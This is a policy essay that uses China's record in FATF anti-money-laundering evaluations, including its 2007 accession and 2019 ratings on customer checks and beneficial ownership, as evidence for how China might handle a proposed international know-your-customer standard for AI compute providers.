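# China's record in FATF anti-money-laundering evaluations as a guide to compute reporting cooperation

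## How FATF evaluations work and what a compute customer standard would copy

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that writes the international rules against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction, and organizes reviews of how well countries follow them. The Group of Seven established it in 1989. Its rules are 40 Recommendations, which each member implements through its own laws. China joined in 2007, had a full review in 2019 and is now in the middle of another. FATF's *Upcoming assessments* lists possible dates of June 2026 for the visit to China and February 2027 for the final discussion.

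In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed requiring companies that rent out large-scale computing power ("compute") to know who their customers are, much as banks must, and to tell the government about some of them. Other researchers have suggested ways to make AI rules international, several using the FATF as a model. There is no international compute rule yet, but China has almost two decades of experience under the FATF, which asks similar things of banks and governments. That record is some evidence of how China would behave if it accepted a common rule for compute.

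### One bank account

Customer due diligence means identifying a customer, verifying the identity and watching the account afterwards. When a small trading company wants to open a bank account, for example, the bank asks for its incorporation papers, checks them against the company register and asks what the account is for. Once the account is open, the bank compares the payments with that purpose.

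A company's register may list a retired schoolteacher as the only shareholder, even though the teacher follows the instructions of a businessman who put up the money and takes the profits. The businessman is the beneficial owner, meaning the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company. A bank that identifies only the schoolteacher can have a complete file without knowing who controls its customer.

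Some months later, large sums begin to arrive from abroad and leave the same day, though a small trading firm has no obvious reason to move money this way. The bank sends the country's financial intelligence unit (FIU) a suspicious-transaction report describing what it saw and why it looks wrong. The FIU analyzes such reports and exchanges information with its foreign counterparts. The American FIU is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

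To learn who sent the money, the FIU has to ask the FIU of the country it came from. The steps up to and including the bank's report take place inside one country, but this request works only if a foreign government chooses to answer. Most FIUs make such requests through the Egmont Group, an international network with a secure channel for them. According to FinCEN's *The Egmont Group of Financial Intelligence Units*, the group began in 1995 with a few national agencies and has grown to more than 160 members.

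### Rules on paper and results in practice

A mutual evaluation is a review of one country by experts from other countries and international bodies, and it includes a visit. It produces two sets of ratings. Technical compliance ratings show whether the country's laws and institutions meet each of the 40 Recommendations. Effectiveness ratings show whether the system works in practice, which assessors judge on 11 goals called Immediate Outcomes. FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* explains that the main emphasis is on effectiveness. The methodology FATF (2022) adopted for the current round defines the scales as follows.

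| Technical compliance | Meaning | Effectiveness | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | No shortcomings | High | Outcome achieved to a very large extent; minor improvements needed |
| Largely compliant | Minor shortcomings | Substantial | Achieved to a large extent; moderate improvements needed |
| Partially compliant | Moderate shortcomings | Moderate | Achieved to some extent; major improvements needed |
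| Non-compliant | Major shortcomings | Low | Not achieved, or only to a negligible extent; fundamental improvements needed |

A rating of "moderate" effectiveness means that the country needs major improvements, although it can sound like a pass. Assessors also consider how important each gap is in that country, rather than simply counting the criteria it meets. One gap can be enough for a "non-compliant" rating if, for example, it leaves out a large part of the financial sector.

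A country can do well on one scale and badly on the other. The FATF considers it unlikely that a country with weak laws will have an effective system, but it does not assume that good laws produce one. For example, Egan and Heim recount that from 1972 to 1985 US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law, and banks' compliance was low. A prediction based only on the text of the law would have been wrong for more than a decade. In 1985, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reporting.

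To get a good effectiveness rating, the assessed country must prove that its system works. If it does not produce the evidence, the FATF tells assessors to conclude that the system is not effective. A low rating can therefore reflect poor practice, a government that withheld evidence, or both. The difference may not matter much for banking policy, but it matters for a compute rule, because a government's willingness to show information to outsiders is part of what one wants to predict. The FATF also tells assessors not to treat the exercise as a statistical one, and to be particularly cautious about comparing one country's numbers with another's, because circumstances and methods of data collection differ so much. The same caution applies to counts of how many foreign requests a country has answered.

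Ratings from different rounds are not fully comparable. The FATF evaluated China in 2019 under its 2013 methodology, in which Immediate Outcome 3 covered supervision and Immediate Outcome 4 covered the precautions that banks and other businesses take. The current methodology divides the same material by sector. Outcome 3 now covers both supervision and precautions for financial institutions and virtual-asset firms, and Outcome 4 covers both for non-financial businesses and professions, such as real-estate agents and lawyers. If China's rating on Outcome 3 or 4 changes in 2027, part of the change may come from the new definitions.

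### From submission to follow-up

An evaluation takes well over a year. The steps below come from the October 2024 text of the FATF's procedures for the current round (FATF, 2024). The FATF's procedures page lists further amendments made in June 2026 (FATF, 2022).

The country and the FATF's secretariat should agree on a broad timetable at least 18 months before the final discussion. The team usually has five or six assessors, mainly officials from member governments, with at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. The FATF evaluates China jointly with two regional bodies, the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering and the Eurasian Group. In joint evaluations, the FATF generally supplies three assessors and the regional bodies one or two.

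**Submission.** Seven months before the visit, the country sends in a completed questionnaire on the laws and institutions it has changed since its last evaluation, and an account of its main risks. It sends evidence on effectiveness about three months later. Meanwhile, the FATF invites all members to describe their experience of cooperating with the country, good or bad, and the team picks out the countries whose answers would be most useful. The assessed country sees everything the others send and can respond.

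This part of an evaluation is the most valuable for anyone interested in information sharing because it comes from the assessed government's partners, while most of the other evidence comes from the government itself. But a government that needs China's help in its next case knows that Chinese officials will read its complaint, so it may well soften what it says.

Assessors visit the country for roughly 13 to 16 working days and spend nine or ten of them in meetings. They meet ministries, supervisors, police and the FIU, as well as banks and other private firms. Officials stay out of the meetings with private firms if their presence might make people less open. Only measures in force by the end of the visit count toward the ratings, so a bill still before parliament does not. Assessors apply the version of the FATF standards in force on a set cut-off date. For an evaluation discussed in February,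 that date is 1 November two calendar years earlier, which for China would be 1 November 2025.

**Plenary discussion.** At least 29 weeks pass between the visit and the plenary, the meeting of all FATF members that adopts the report. In that time the team writes two drafts, the country comments on both, and three outside reviewers check the second for quality and consistency. The reviewers can criticize the draft but cannot change it. The country and the team then meet in person to resolve the disagreements they can. Six weeks before the plenary the draft goes to every delegation, and the list of issues for debate narrows to about five, with a maximum of seven.

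The plenary debate usually lasts three or four hours. The procedures do not provide for a vote, but the plenary can order changes to a report if there is consensus to make them. A government that objects to a finding therefore cannot remove it on its own, even if it represents a large country. It can, however, argue its case in comments on every draft and again at the plenary.

**Follow-up.** Each report lists a few key recommended actions, and the FATF gives countries three years to deal with the deficiencies. How closely anyone checks depends on the ratings. A country with good results goes into regular follow-up, where it assesses its own progress on effectiveness and sends the result to the other members. No one independently analyzes that assessment, though experts do examine any request for a better technical rating. A country that needs major improvements goes into enhanced follow-up,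 where experts from other members also analyze its progress on the recommended actions. The weakest systems go to a separate review group, whose work can end in a public listing. Between evaluations, outsiders can get a fairly good picture of whether a country has changed its laws, but often a much poorer one of whether banks and officials behave differently.

The current round of FATF evaluations began in 2024 and runs on a six-year cycle, so a government could go six years between full inspections. Earlier rounds took ten years on average. The largest AI training runs and the companies behind them can change completely in six years, so ratings under a compute standard that copied the FATF's timetable would often be out of date.

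### The proposals for compute

Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, when US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was using their most advanced chips. American export controls restricted the sale of those chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent them by the hour. The scheme was meant to close that gap and to give the government early sight of powerful AI systems in development.

The duties would begin at a threshold, which Egan and Heim defined as a total number of computing operations. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, and reviewing the threshold regularly. Providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert hours into operations, so they could measure use without looking at a customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested alerts at 50% and 80% of the threshold. As a customer approached it, the provider would have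 to complete its checks or cut off access.

The checks follow banking practice closely. A provider would collect the customer's incorporation papers, registered address and directors, and the names, birth dates and nationalities of its beneficial owners. Egan and Heim adopt an American definition of beneficial owner, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. The customer would also have to state in broad terms what the computing power was for, and the provider would watch for usage that did not match that purpose.

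They expected evasion because it had already happened in banking. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 a day, people began splitting their payments, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could likewise divide a large project among several accounts or providers. They proposed that providers share information with each other, which would need care under US competition law, and that the government carry out spot checks.

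The United States had already begun work on a looser version, though it would have been American law rather than a common standard. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify and record the identity of people opening accounts, as a measure against cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule for foreign customers in January 2024. The proposal would also have required providers to report foreign customers who were training large AI models with potential for malicious cyber use, a requirement that came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The 2021 order remained in force, so the identity check still had a legal basis, but the rule appears to have remained a proposal.

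Egan and Heim only sketched the international side. They wanted the United States to talk to partners first and later build an intergovernmental organization "like the FATF" to share information on risks and align standards. The partners they discussed were the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, but not China. In their scheme, China is mainly a reason for having the rules. Links to a "country of concern" are among the signs that would lead a provider to report a customer.

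Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, developed the institutional side much further and covered more than compute. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for meeting minimum standards of AI oversight. National regulators would deal with firms directly, which they hoped would reassure governments worried that inspectors might leak industrial secrets. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) drew the same lesson from the FATF and the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping, which monitor whether jurisdictions adopt the right regulations and, in some cases, enforce them.

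Trager and colleagues propose a stronger penalty than the FATF's. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them specialized chips. A country might have to adopt those import bans to be certified. Punishment would then be the default, whereas governments normally have to organize to punish a rule-breaker. A government facing such a penalty has a stronger reason to comply than one facing a critical report, so China's conduct under the milder pressure of FATF reviews may be a poor guide to its conduct under this plan. China also seems unlikely to agree to the plan unless it had a large say in who was certified.

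Later work has continued to develop the idea, but it has not become law. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) expanded on the role of compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty that would go far beyond customer checks by limiting the size of training runs and requiring large clusters of AI chips to be monitored. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is closer to Egan and Heim. It rates customer checks as a strong fit for domestic regulation and presents the FATF model as a way to harmonize them across countries without a formal treaty. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) is more cautious about borrowing from existing regimes. After reviewing several, including those for aviation and shipping, it concludes that AI governance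 "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models."

The compute customer standard discussed here is a hypothetical international rule. Under it, compute providers would identify large customers, keep records and report certain uses, and governments would share some of that information. Governments have not agreed on a text, and no organization could evaluate them against one.

### What corresponds to what

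The provider duties in the table follow Egan and Heim. The last row goes further than they did, because a common standard would need some rule on governments' duties to each other. "R." stands for Recommendation.

| Duty | Under a compute standard | FATF counterpart | What the FATF asks for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer identification | Provider verifies the company, its directors and its stated purpose before it crosses the threshold, then watches usage | R.10 | Banks identify and verify customers and monitor the relationship |
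| Ownership | Provider finds and verifies the beneficial owners | R.24 | Governments ensure that accurate ownership information on companies exists and that authorities can get it quickly |
| Records | Provider keeps records of large-scale compute that it supplied or refused | R.11 | Banks keep customer and transaction records for at least five years |
| Reports | Provider reports customers who match a high-risk profile | R.20 | Banks promptly report suspicious transactions to the FIU |
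| Supervision | A regulator checks providers and penalizes failures | R.26 to R.28 | Supervisors monitor banks and certain other businesses, with powers to inspect and penalize |
| Exchange with other governments | Authorities pass on customer information, on request or unprompted | R.40 and Immediate Outcome 2 | FIUs, supervisors and police exchange information with foreign counterparts, and the exchange produces useful results |

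Ownership is the closest analogy in the table, because a cloud company checking who is behind a customer would consult the same company registers as banks and meet the same front men. If Chinese ownership data are unreliable for banks, they will be unreliable for compute providers from the start. Egan and Heim expected customers to have the necessary papers ready because their banks already require them. That is reassuring only where the banks identify the real owner behind the front man.

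Reporting is a looser match, because a bank reports when it becomes suspicious, whereas a compute provider in the proposed scheme would report customers who fit a government-written profile. Several items in the profile come from American sanctions and export-control lists that include many Chinese companies, and China would not accept those as triggers in a common standard. Other items could stay, such as unclear sources of funding or an order far larger than today's leading models require.

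The compute proposals offer least on information exchange between governments. Egan and Heim list in detail what a provider should collect, including owners' home addresses, but do not specify which customer data one government should give another, how quickly, or on what grounds it could refuse. The FATF and the Egmont Group have worked on those problems for decades, so China's financial record is almost the only systematic evidence for this row.

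### Two predictions

What China's record can help to predict is really two things.

Domestic implementation is how well China would apply the rule at home. China would have to write the duties into law, and its providers would have to identify large customers and their real owners, keep records and submit reports. Its regulators would have to detect providers that failed to do so. The relevant evidence is China's ratings on R.10, R.11, R.20, R.24 and R.26 to R.28, and on the Immediate Outcomes for supervision, preventive measures and company ownership. A government can want this information for its own reasons, whatever it has promised other countries.

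Foreign sharing is how much of the resulting information China would give to other governments. Suppose a foreign regulator suspected that a company had split a training run between a provider in its own country and one in China, and asked Beijing who the Chinese customer was. The prediction covers whether China would answer, how long it would take, and whether it would name the owner or only confirm that the company exists. It also covers whether China would ever send a warning unprompted. The evidence is China's results on R.40 and Immediate Outcome 2, the numbers of requests it has answered and sent, and the laws that limit what its officials and companies may hand over. A high score on the domestic duties would be weak evidence of foreign sharing, because China can keep a customer database that serves its own regulators well without giving foreign regulators any access to it.

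## China's entry into the FATF and its first evaluation

China built most of its anti-money-laundering system in about five years, and did much of that work in the months before the FATF decided whether to admit it as a member.

China began by coordinating the agencies involved at home, which have met since 2002 in an Anti-Money Laundering Joint Ministerial Conference that directs policy across the government. According to the Eurasian Group (EAG) country profile *People's Republic of China*, the conference has 21 member agencies and is headed by the central bank, the People's Bank of China (PBC). In 2004 the PBC opened the China Anti-Money Laundering Monitoring and Analysis Center (CAMLMAC), the part of China's financial intelligence unit (FIU) that deals with foreign FIUs.

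In October 2004 China, Russia and four other former Soviet republics founded the Eurasian Group. The FATF expected applicants to be active in such a regional body. The older Asia/Pacific Group was an awkward choice for Beijing because Taiwan is a member, and China did not participate in it until 2009. Early in 2005 China became an FATF observer, so its officials could attend meetings but could not take part in decisions.

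To join the FATF in those years, an applicant had to be strategically important, commit at the political level to the Recommendations and agree to an evaluation. Its laws also had to make it a crime to launder the proceeds of serious crime, and require financial institutions to identify customers and report suspicious transactions. China was large enough to count as strategically important, but its laws were weak. The laundering offense covered only the proceeds of drug crime, organized crime, terrorism and smuggling, and the duties on banks came from central-bank rules, not a dedicated statute.

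In June 2006, China amended its criminal law to add bribery, embezzlement and financial fraud to the crimes whose proceeds are covered by the money laundering offence. In October, the legislature passed the Anti-Money Laundering Law, which took effect on 1 January 2007. The People's Bank of China and the other financial regulators issued detailed rules on customer identification in June 2007, the same month the FATF admitted China as a member.

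The FATF adopted the evaluation of China and admitted the country as a member at its June 2007 plenary. BFSB's *FATF Concludes June Plenary* (2007), a notice from the Bahamas Financial Services Board, reports both decisions. China's anti-money-laundering law had then been in force for less than six months.

### The 2006 law

The Anti-Money Laundering Law created most of the domestic duties that a compute standard would copy. Financial institutions had to identify their customers, keep records for at least five years, and report large and suspicious transactions. The PBC could inspect them and fine an institution up to 500,000 yuan for a serious failure, or up to 5 million yuan if money laundering resulted.

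The law was much weaker outside the financial sector. It gave "specific non-financial institutions" the same kind of duties, but Article 35 left it to the PBC and other ministries to decide later which businesses these were and what they had to do. That took many years. At the end of 2017, none of China's approximately 130,000 real-estate agencies and more than 26,000 law firms were under anti-money-laundering supervision.

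The law's short chapter on international cooperation let the PBC exchange information with foreign counterparts, under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. It set no deadline for answering a request and did not list the grounds on which the PBC could refuse one. A bank could be fined for ignoring its duties under the law, but the PBC faced no penalty under it for leaving a foreign request unanswered. A revised version replaced this law in 2025.

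### Why China wanted to join

Chinese banks wanted to open branches abroad, and foreign regulators took an interest in how China dealt with money laundering. Under American law, for example, the Federal Reserve could approve a foreign bank's application for a US branch even if the bank's home supervision did not yet meet the usual standard, as long as the home authorities were working toward it. In deciding, the Federal Reserve could consider whether the home country was taking part in multilateral efforts against money laundering. In November 2007, about five months after China joined the FATF, the Federal Reserve approved a New York branch for China Merchants Bank. The approval shows that membership had a practical use for a Chinese bank, though it does not prove that membership decided the outcome, since the Federal Reserve weighed many other factors.

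Corrupt officials who fled abroad were another reason for China to join. In 2001 three men who had managed the Bank of China's branch in Kaiping, in southern China, fled to North America after stealing about $485 million, which they had moved out through Hong Kong. To recover money like that, China needed foreign police and banks to trace it and foreign courts to accept its requests. FATF members commit to having the laws and agencies that such cases depend on, and China's membership makes it harder for the others to dismiss it as a country with no anti-money-laundering system of its own. Membership does not give China a right to extradition or to the return of assets.

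This motive matters for the prediction about foreign sharing because it made China want information from other countries. A government that expects to send many requests has some reason to answer those it receives. Under a compute standard, China would have that reason only if its regulators often needed to know who was renting chips in other countries.

China also cared about its standing. It had joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the FATF was another body in which richer countries had written rules that affected it. Members help write those rules and judge other countries. CAMLMAC's *FATF Publishes Mutual Evaluation Report on Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorist Financing Measures* (2019) calls the FATF "the world's most influential inter-governmental body" in its field, and mentions China's full membership in the next sentence. But prestige only partly explains China's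 decision to join, since the Egmont Group also confers some standing and China has not joined it.

These motives had little to do with pleasing the FATF's assessors for its own sake. The rules also suited the Chinese government because it limits how much money its citizens may take abroad and wants to detect evasion. It would probably have adopted some of them anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

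### The 2007 evaluation

FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of China* (2007) credits the country with significant progress "in a very short time" after the laws of 2006, but also identifies many gaps.

The FATF then had 49 Recommendations, 40 on money laundering and nine special ones on terrorist financing. According to Civic Research Institute's *FATF Mutual Evaluation of China Finds Rapid Progress, But Significant Deficiencies* (2007), China was fully compliant with eight, largely or partially compliant with 32, and non-compliant with nine. The United Kingdom, whose report was adopted at the same plenary, was fully compliant with 24. The figure of 32 doesn't show how many of China's ratings were satisfactory, because the FATF treats "largely compliant" as good enough but not "partially compliant".

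These ratings are also not equivalent to the 2019 ratings for technical compliance, because the 2004 methodology gave each Recommendation a single rating for both the law and its use in practice. There was little practice to assess because the laws were so new.

On customer identification, the FATF found that China had only recently enacted comprehensive preventive measures and that these were "still relatively limited" against its requirements, so a bank could comply fully with Chinese rules and still fall short of international ones. The measures applied to a broad range of financial institutions, and the FATF wanted China to extend them to more non-financial businesses.

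Among the subjects that matter for compute reporting, China did worst on company ownership. The assessors found a robust basic framework for preventing the misuse of companies, but information on beneficial owners was not available, which they called a "major shortcoming".

The main findings don't mention the FIU or cooperation with foreign governments. CAMLMAC, the PBC's Anti-Money Laundering Bureau and the PBC's provincial divisions (36 by EAG's count) shared the FIU's work, an unusual structure that remains in place. In 2019 the FATF rated the FIU only partially compliant.

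The assessors also criticized Chinese prosecutors for rarely charging anyone with money laundering unless it arose from another crime they already knew about. They faulted the law for not covering self-laundering, which is laundering the proceeds of one's own crime. They also criticized China for having no separate mechanism for freezing terrorists' assets.

The FATF admitted China even though it had nine failing grades and no reliable ownership data. It required China to have the basic laws in place and to accept inspection, and let it address the remaining problems later.

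### Follow-up, and what it left undone

The results put China into enhanced follow-up. The FATF's *Follow-up Report to the Mutual Evaluation Report of China* says this was because China received low ratings on some of the 16 "Core and Key" Recommendations, which the FATF considered the most important. China reported on its progress at each plenary.

The Eurasian Group (EAG) ran its own follow-up and was fairly gentle. In an EAG record of the process, the group promised to consider how difficult one issue was for China and how long implementation would take. Its questions could still be detailed. The 2007 report did not cover whether Chinese banks needed senior managers' approval before opening an account for a foreign bank, so the group proposed asking for the legislation. It also expected FATF and EAG experts to visit China in June 2008.

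China continued to legislate. The customer identification rules took effect in August 2007. In 2009 the Supreme People's Court told judges how they could infer that a defendant knew money came from crime, which made convictions easier. In October 2011 the legislature passed a decision on counterterrorism that created a legal basis for freezing terrorist assets. The FATF released China from follow-up in early 2012.

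To leave, a country generally had to bring the core and key Recommendations up to about the level of "largely compliant". The core Recommendations included those on customer due diligence and the money laundering offense, and the key ones included the freezing of terrorist assets. The Recommendations on the beneficial ownership of companies and on the duties of lawyers, estate agents and other non-financial businesses were neither core nor key.

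| Fault found in 2007 | Did leaving follow-up depend on it? | Position in 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited rules on customer due diligence | Yes (core) | Better, still not fully compliant |
| Self-laundering not a crime | Yes (core) | Unchanged; offense rated partially compliant |
| No mechanism to freeze terrorist assets | Yes (key) | Legal basis in place, with serious gaps |
| No information on beneficial owners | No | Still no requirement to register owners |
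| Few duties on non-financial businesses | No | Still no effective supervision |

Most of the deficiencies that reappeared in 2019 had never been fixed. FATF's *China's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019) lists the laundering offense as partially compliant, twelve years after the first assessors had asked China to criminalize self-laundering. The FATF had ended China's follow-up before China did so. China criminalized self-laundering in 2021, and FATF's *China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* records a better rating for the offense.

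The pattern is consistent with a government that did what the next decision depended on and postponed the rest. The delay may also have been bureaucratic, because other agencies were responsible for the unfinished parts. The PBC leads on money laundering and has direct power over banks, but the Ministry of Justice licenses lawyers, the housing ministry supervises real estate, and the market regulator keeps the company register. Getting all of them to act is harder than writing rules for banks, whatever Beijing's intentions. Both explanations are probably partly true, and both suggest that China may take a decade to implement any part of a compute standard that is not a condition of entry or of some later benefit.

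### The presidency

China held the FATF presidency from July 2019 to June 2020, after a year as vice-president. Its term began less than three months after the FATF published a rather critical evaluation of China.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, set out the case against China's FATF presidency in *Credibility Gap* (2019), two weeks before the term began. It argued that China's results were so poor in several areas that the FATF could plausibly send it to the review group for the weakest systems, perhaps at the same meeting where China took over. A president has considerable power over the year's agenda, and FDD feared that China would neglect subjects that drew attention to its own failings. It also worried that Beijing would use the position against Taiwan or to influence Hong Kong.

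FDD's evidence varies in strength. It cites an estimate of $1.08 trillion in illicit outflows from China between 2002 and 2011, but much of that money was evading Beijing's own currency controls, so the figure is better evidence about China's capacity to enforce its rules than about its good faith. FDD also points to ZTE and Huawei, which US agencies accused of evading American sanctions and export controls on Iran. The FATF's standards require countries to enforce United Nations sanctions, and evading American sanctions does not in itself breach those standards. The Bank of Dandong case is stronger evidence, because in 2017 the US Treasury found that this Chinese bank had handled millions of dollars for companies involved in North Korea's weapons programs, which UN sanctions forbid. FDD saw the case as a reason to doubt that China would enforce the rules when they conflicted with its foreign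 policy.

However, the FATF presidency did not depend on good evaluation results. FDD concedes that earlier presidents, including the United States, also had some low scores, and the United States, like China, was weak on company ownership. FATF's *Executive Summary* (2019) credits China with well-established domestic coordination and says that its initiatives since 2002 had improved its understanding of the risks. The FATF put China in enhanced follow-up and did not send it to the review group.

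China's year in the chair went better than FDD had feared. FDD had said in advance that one test would be whether the FATF reimposed the countermeasures on Iran that it had suspended after the 2015 nuclear deal. The FATF reimposed them in full in February 2020, with Xiangmin Liu of the PBC presiding. China could have obstructed the decision, because the FATF works by consensus. China also made the illegal wildlife trade a priority, although FDD had called China the world's largest market for it. That choice is hard to reconcile with the prediction that Beijing would avoid embarrassing subjects.

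Still, China chaired meetings competently without having to hand over a customer's name or open a company register, so the presidency is only slight evidence about either prediction. It mainly suggests that China can work within a technical body's procedures once it has joined.

### How far one accession carries

China passed an anti-money-laundering law, widened a criminal offense and accepted foreign inspectors to join the FATF, and it did the most visible work shortly before the FATF's decision. This is decent evidence that China will change its laws to join a body it wants to belong to. Its accession provides very little evidence about whether it will share information with other governments, because the FATF admitted China based on its domestic laws, before it had much of a record of answering foreign requests.

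A compute standard might not attract China the way FATF membership did. Membership helped Chinese banks abroad and helped China pursue fugitives, and the rules gave Beijing information it already wanted about its own citizens' money. China's entry into the FATF would be a reasonable guide if a compute standard offered access to advanced chips or foreign cloud markets. But if the standard mainly gave other governments a view of Chinese AI developers, China would have much less reason to repeat what it did in 2006 and 2007.

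## What the 2019 evaluation found on customer checks and company ownership

The FATF next examined China in full in 2018, eleven years after admitting it. FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2019) is the most detailed outside account of how Chinese institutions check their customers. China's rules on customer checks were fairly close to the international standard, but banks applied them poorly. Both the rules and the practice on company ownership were weak.

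### The visit and the ratings

International Monetary Fund staff led the nine-person assessment team, which also included a New Zealand detective, a Portuguese prosecutor and the executive secretary of the Eurasian Group. The team worked in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen from 9 to 27 July 2018 and, according to CAMLMAC, interviewed more than 900 people from over 100 institutions. The FATF adopted the report in February 2019 and published it in April. The ratings cover only mainland China, so they do not apply to, for example, a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Hong Kong.

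The assessors depended on the Chinese government for much of their evidence. It supplied the statistics, some of which were only samples because Chinese courts do not publish all their judgments. It also chose the private firms the assessors met, although the assessors agreed to the choice. A government choosing firms for its own evaluation will probably pick ones that make a good impression, so I would give more weight to the bad things the assessors learned from those firms than to the good ones.

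The FATF rated China compliant with 7 of the 40 Recommendations, largely compliant with 15, partially compliant with 12 and non-compliant with 6. It gave China no "high" ratings for effectiveness, 3 "substantial", 4 "moderate" and 4 "low".

| Immediate Outcome | Effectiveness | Ratings on some related rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Risk, policy and coordination | Substantial | R.1 largely compliant; R.2 compliant |
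| 2. International cooperation | Moderate | R.37, R.39 and R.40 largely compliant; R.38 partially compliant |
| 3. Supervision | Moderate | R.26 partially compliant; R.27 largely compliant; R.28 non-compliant |
| 4. Preventive measures | Low | R.10 and R.20 largely compliant; R.11 compliant; R.12 partially compliant; R.22 and R.23 non-compliant |
| 5. Company and trust ownership | Low | R.24 and R.25 non-compliant |
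| 6. Use of financial intelligence | Moderate | R.29 partially compliant |
| 7. Money laundering investigations and prosecutions | Moderate | R.3 partially compliant |
| 8. Confiscation | Substantial | R.4 compliant |
| 9. Terrorist financing investigations and prosecutions | Substantial | R.5 largely compliant |
| 10. Preventing terrorist financing, including sanctions | Low | R.6 and R.8 partially compliant |
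| 11. Sanctions against weapons proliferation | Low | R.7 non-compliant |

### Customer checks at financial institutions

China's rules on customer due diligence were stricter than the FATF's in at least one respect. Financial institutions had to identify one-off customers who moved RMB 10,000, or $1,000 in foreign currency, while the FATF sets the threshold at $15,000. Institutions could not open anonymous accounts, and they had to trace a corporate customer's ownership through each layer to the person in control. The FATF rated the rules largely compliant but had three main criticisms. Institutions had no explicit duty to identify a company's ultimate owner, as distinct from the person who controlled it. Some customers were exempt from ownership checks, and the rules for life insurance and online payments had gaps.

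Banks could usually tell whether an individual customer's identity card was genuine, because they checked it against a national database. In 2017, one commercial bank rejected 3,126 attempts to open accounts with false papers. Inspectors from the PBC, the central bank, still commonly found incomplete files and expired documents.

Corporate customers were much harder to check. Many institutions, including banks, did not properly understand what a beneficial owner was. Most accepted the customer's own statement or recorded whoever held at least 25% of the shares. A bank working this way would have recorded the retired schoolteacher in the earlier example as the trading company's beneficial owner. Institutions told the assessors that beneficial owners rarely controlled companies by means other than shareholding, but they would seldom have found such people without looking for them.

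The strongest evidence on this point is the Chinese government's own account, because governments do not usually invent failings in their own banks. In its first national assessment of money laundering risks, completed in 2017, the government wrote that "most banks do not carry out checks of ownership."

The institutions also did poorly at establishing a customer's purpose and at later monitoring, both of which Egan and Heim's scheme for compute relies on. They generally did not work out what a new customer wanted the account for. Some payment companies collected information about customers but did not use it when looking for unusual transactions. When the checks were incomplete, a few institutions, including some banks, sometimes limited customers' transactions instead of turning them away. Most institutions did keep records effectively.

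The number of suspicious-transaction reports fell from 29.7 million in 2012 to 5.4 million in 2016. The drop alone is weak evidence of poor reporting, because the PBC had been asking institutions to stop filing reports merely to protect themselves, and reports of the most serious kind rose from 4,800 to 8,504. It is more concerning that only about one institution in five filed any report in 2016. The FATF considered the total modest for a financial sector of China's size. It also found that institutions usually took 10 to 15 days to report an unusual transaction after noticing it.

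China got a good rating for the rules and the lowest possible one for the practice partly because of timing. The PBC issued its main notice on beneficial owners in 2017 and added requirements in 2018, so banks had had little time to change their habits. The ratings also differ in scope, since R.10 concerns the rules for financial institutions, while Immediate Outcome 4 also covers estate agents, lawyers and other businesses that did almost nothing. The gap between rules and practice is therefore somewhat smaller than the two ratings suggest.

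The assessors gave banks the most weight, and they concluded that customer checks by financial institutions were generally ineffective. They found the institutions moderately effective at reporting suspicious transactions and applying extra checks to risky customers.

### Online lenders and non-financial businesses

Online lenders matched borrowers with investors through websites and phone apps. In the third quarter of 2018, China had 2,057 of these lenders, with about RMB 872 billion in outstanding loans. The Anti-Money Laundering Law did not cover the lenders. The PBC and several ministries had made the PBC their supervisor in 2015, but it had not inspected any of them by the time the FATF visited. The lenders did not try to find out who owned or controlled their corporate customers, and they filed no suspicious-transaction reports.

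In some ways, these lenders resemble compute providers more closely than banks do. They were young companies in a fast-growing business, they met their customers online, and the central bank had not supervised them for long. Their record suggests that Chinese cloud companies could have a designated regulator for years before it actually regulates them. The comparison is probably too pessimistic in one respect, since far fewer companies sell compute on a large scale than offered small loans in 2018, and a regulator could supervise all of them.

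Non-financial businesses did no better. After more than ten years of discussion, the PBC and other ministries had not settled which of these businesses the 2006 law covered. During the assessors' visit, the PBC announced that it had designated the businesses. Its notice took effect on 26 July 2018, one day before the visit ended. The FATF refused to count the notice because the law required the PBC to act together with the ministries responsible for each sector, and Chinese officials could not show that it had done so. From January 2017 to mid-2018, five non-financial businesses filed a total of six suspicious-transaction reports.

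The last-minute notice resembles the rush of legislation before China's admission in 2007. Anyone evaluating China under a compute standard should ask how long each rule has been in use, and treat rules issued in the few months before the evaluation as plans.

During the visit, the assessors also interviewed several company service providers, the firms that set up companies for clients and supply them with business addresses. China's national risk assessment had stated that the country had no such sector, and documents alone would have hidden the error. Even a three-week visit with a program that the hosts helped to arrange can correct an official account.

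### Who owns a company

China had almost 24 million limited liability companies at the time. Anyone could look up their registered shareholders online, which is more than some countries offer. But the register did not record beneficial owners, and companies did not have to know who theirs were. The FATF rated China non-compliant on both ownership Recommendations, R.24 for companies and R.25 for trusts, and gave it a low rating for effectiveness. The trust rating matters less because few people in China seem to use the domestic trusts it covers, though foreign trusts own some Chinese companies.

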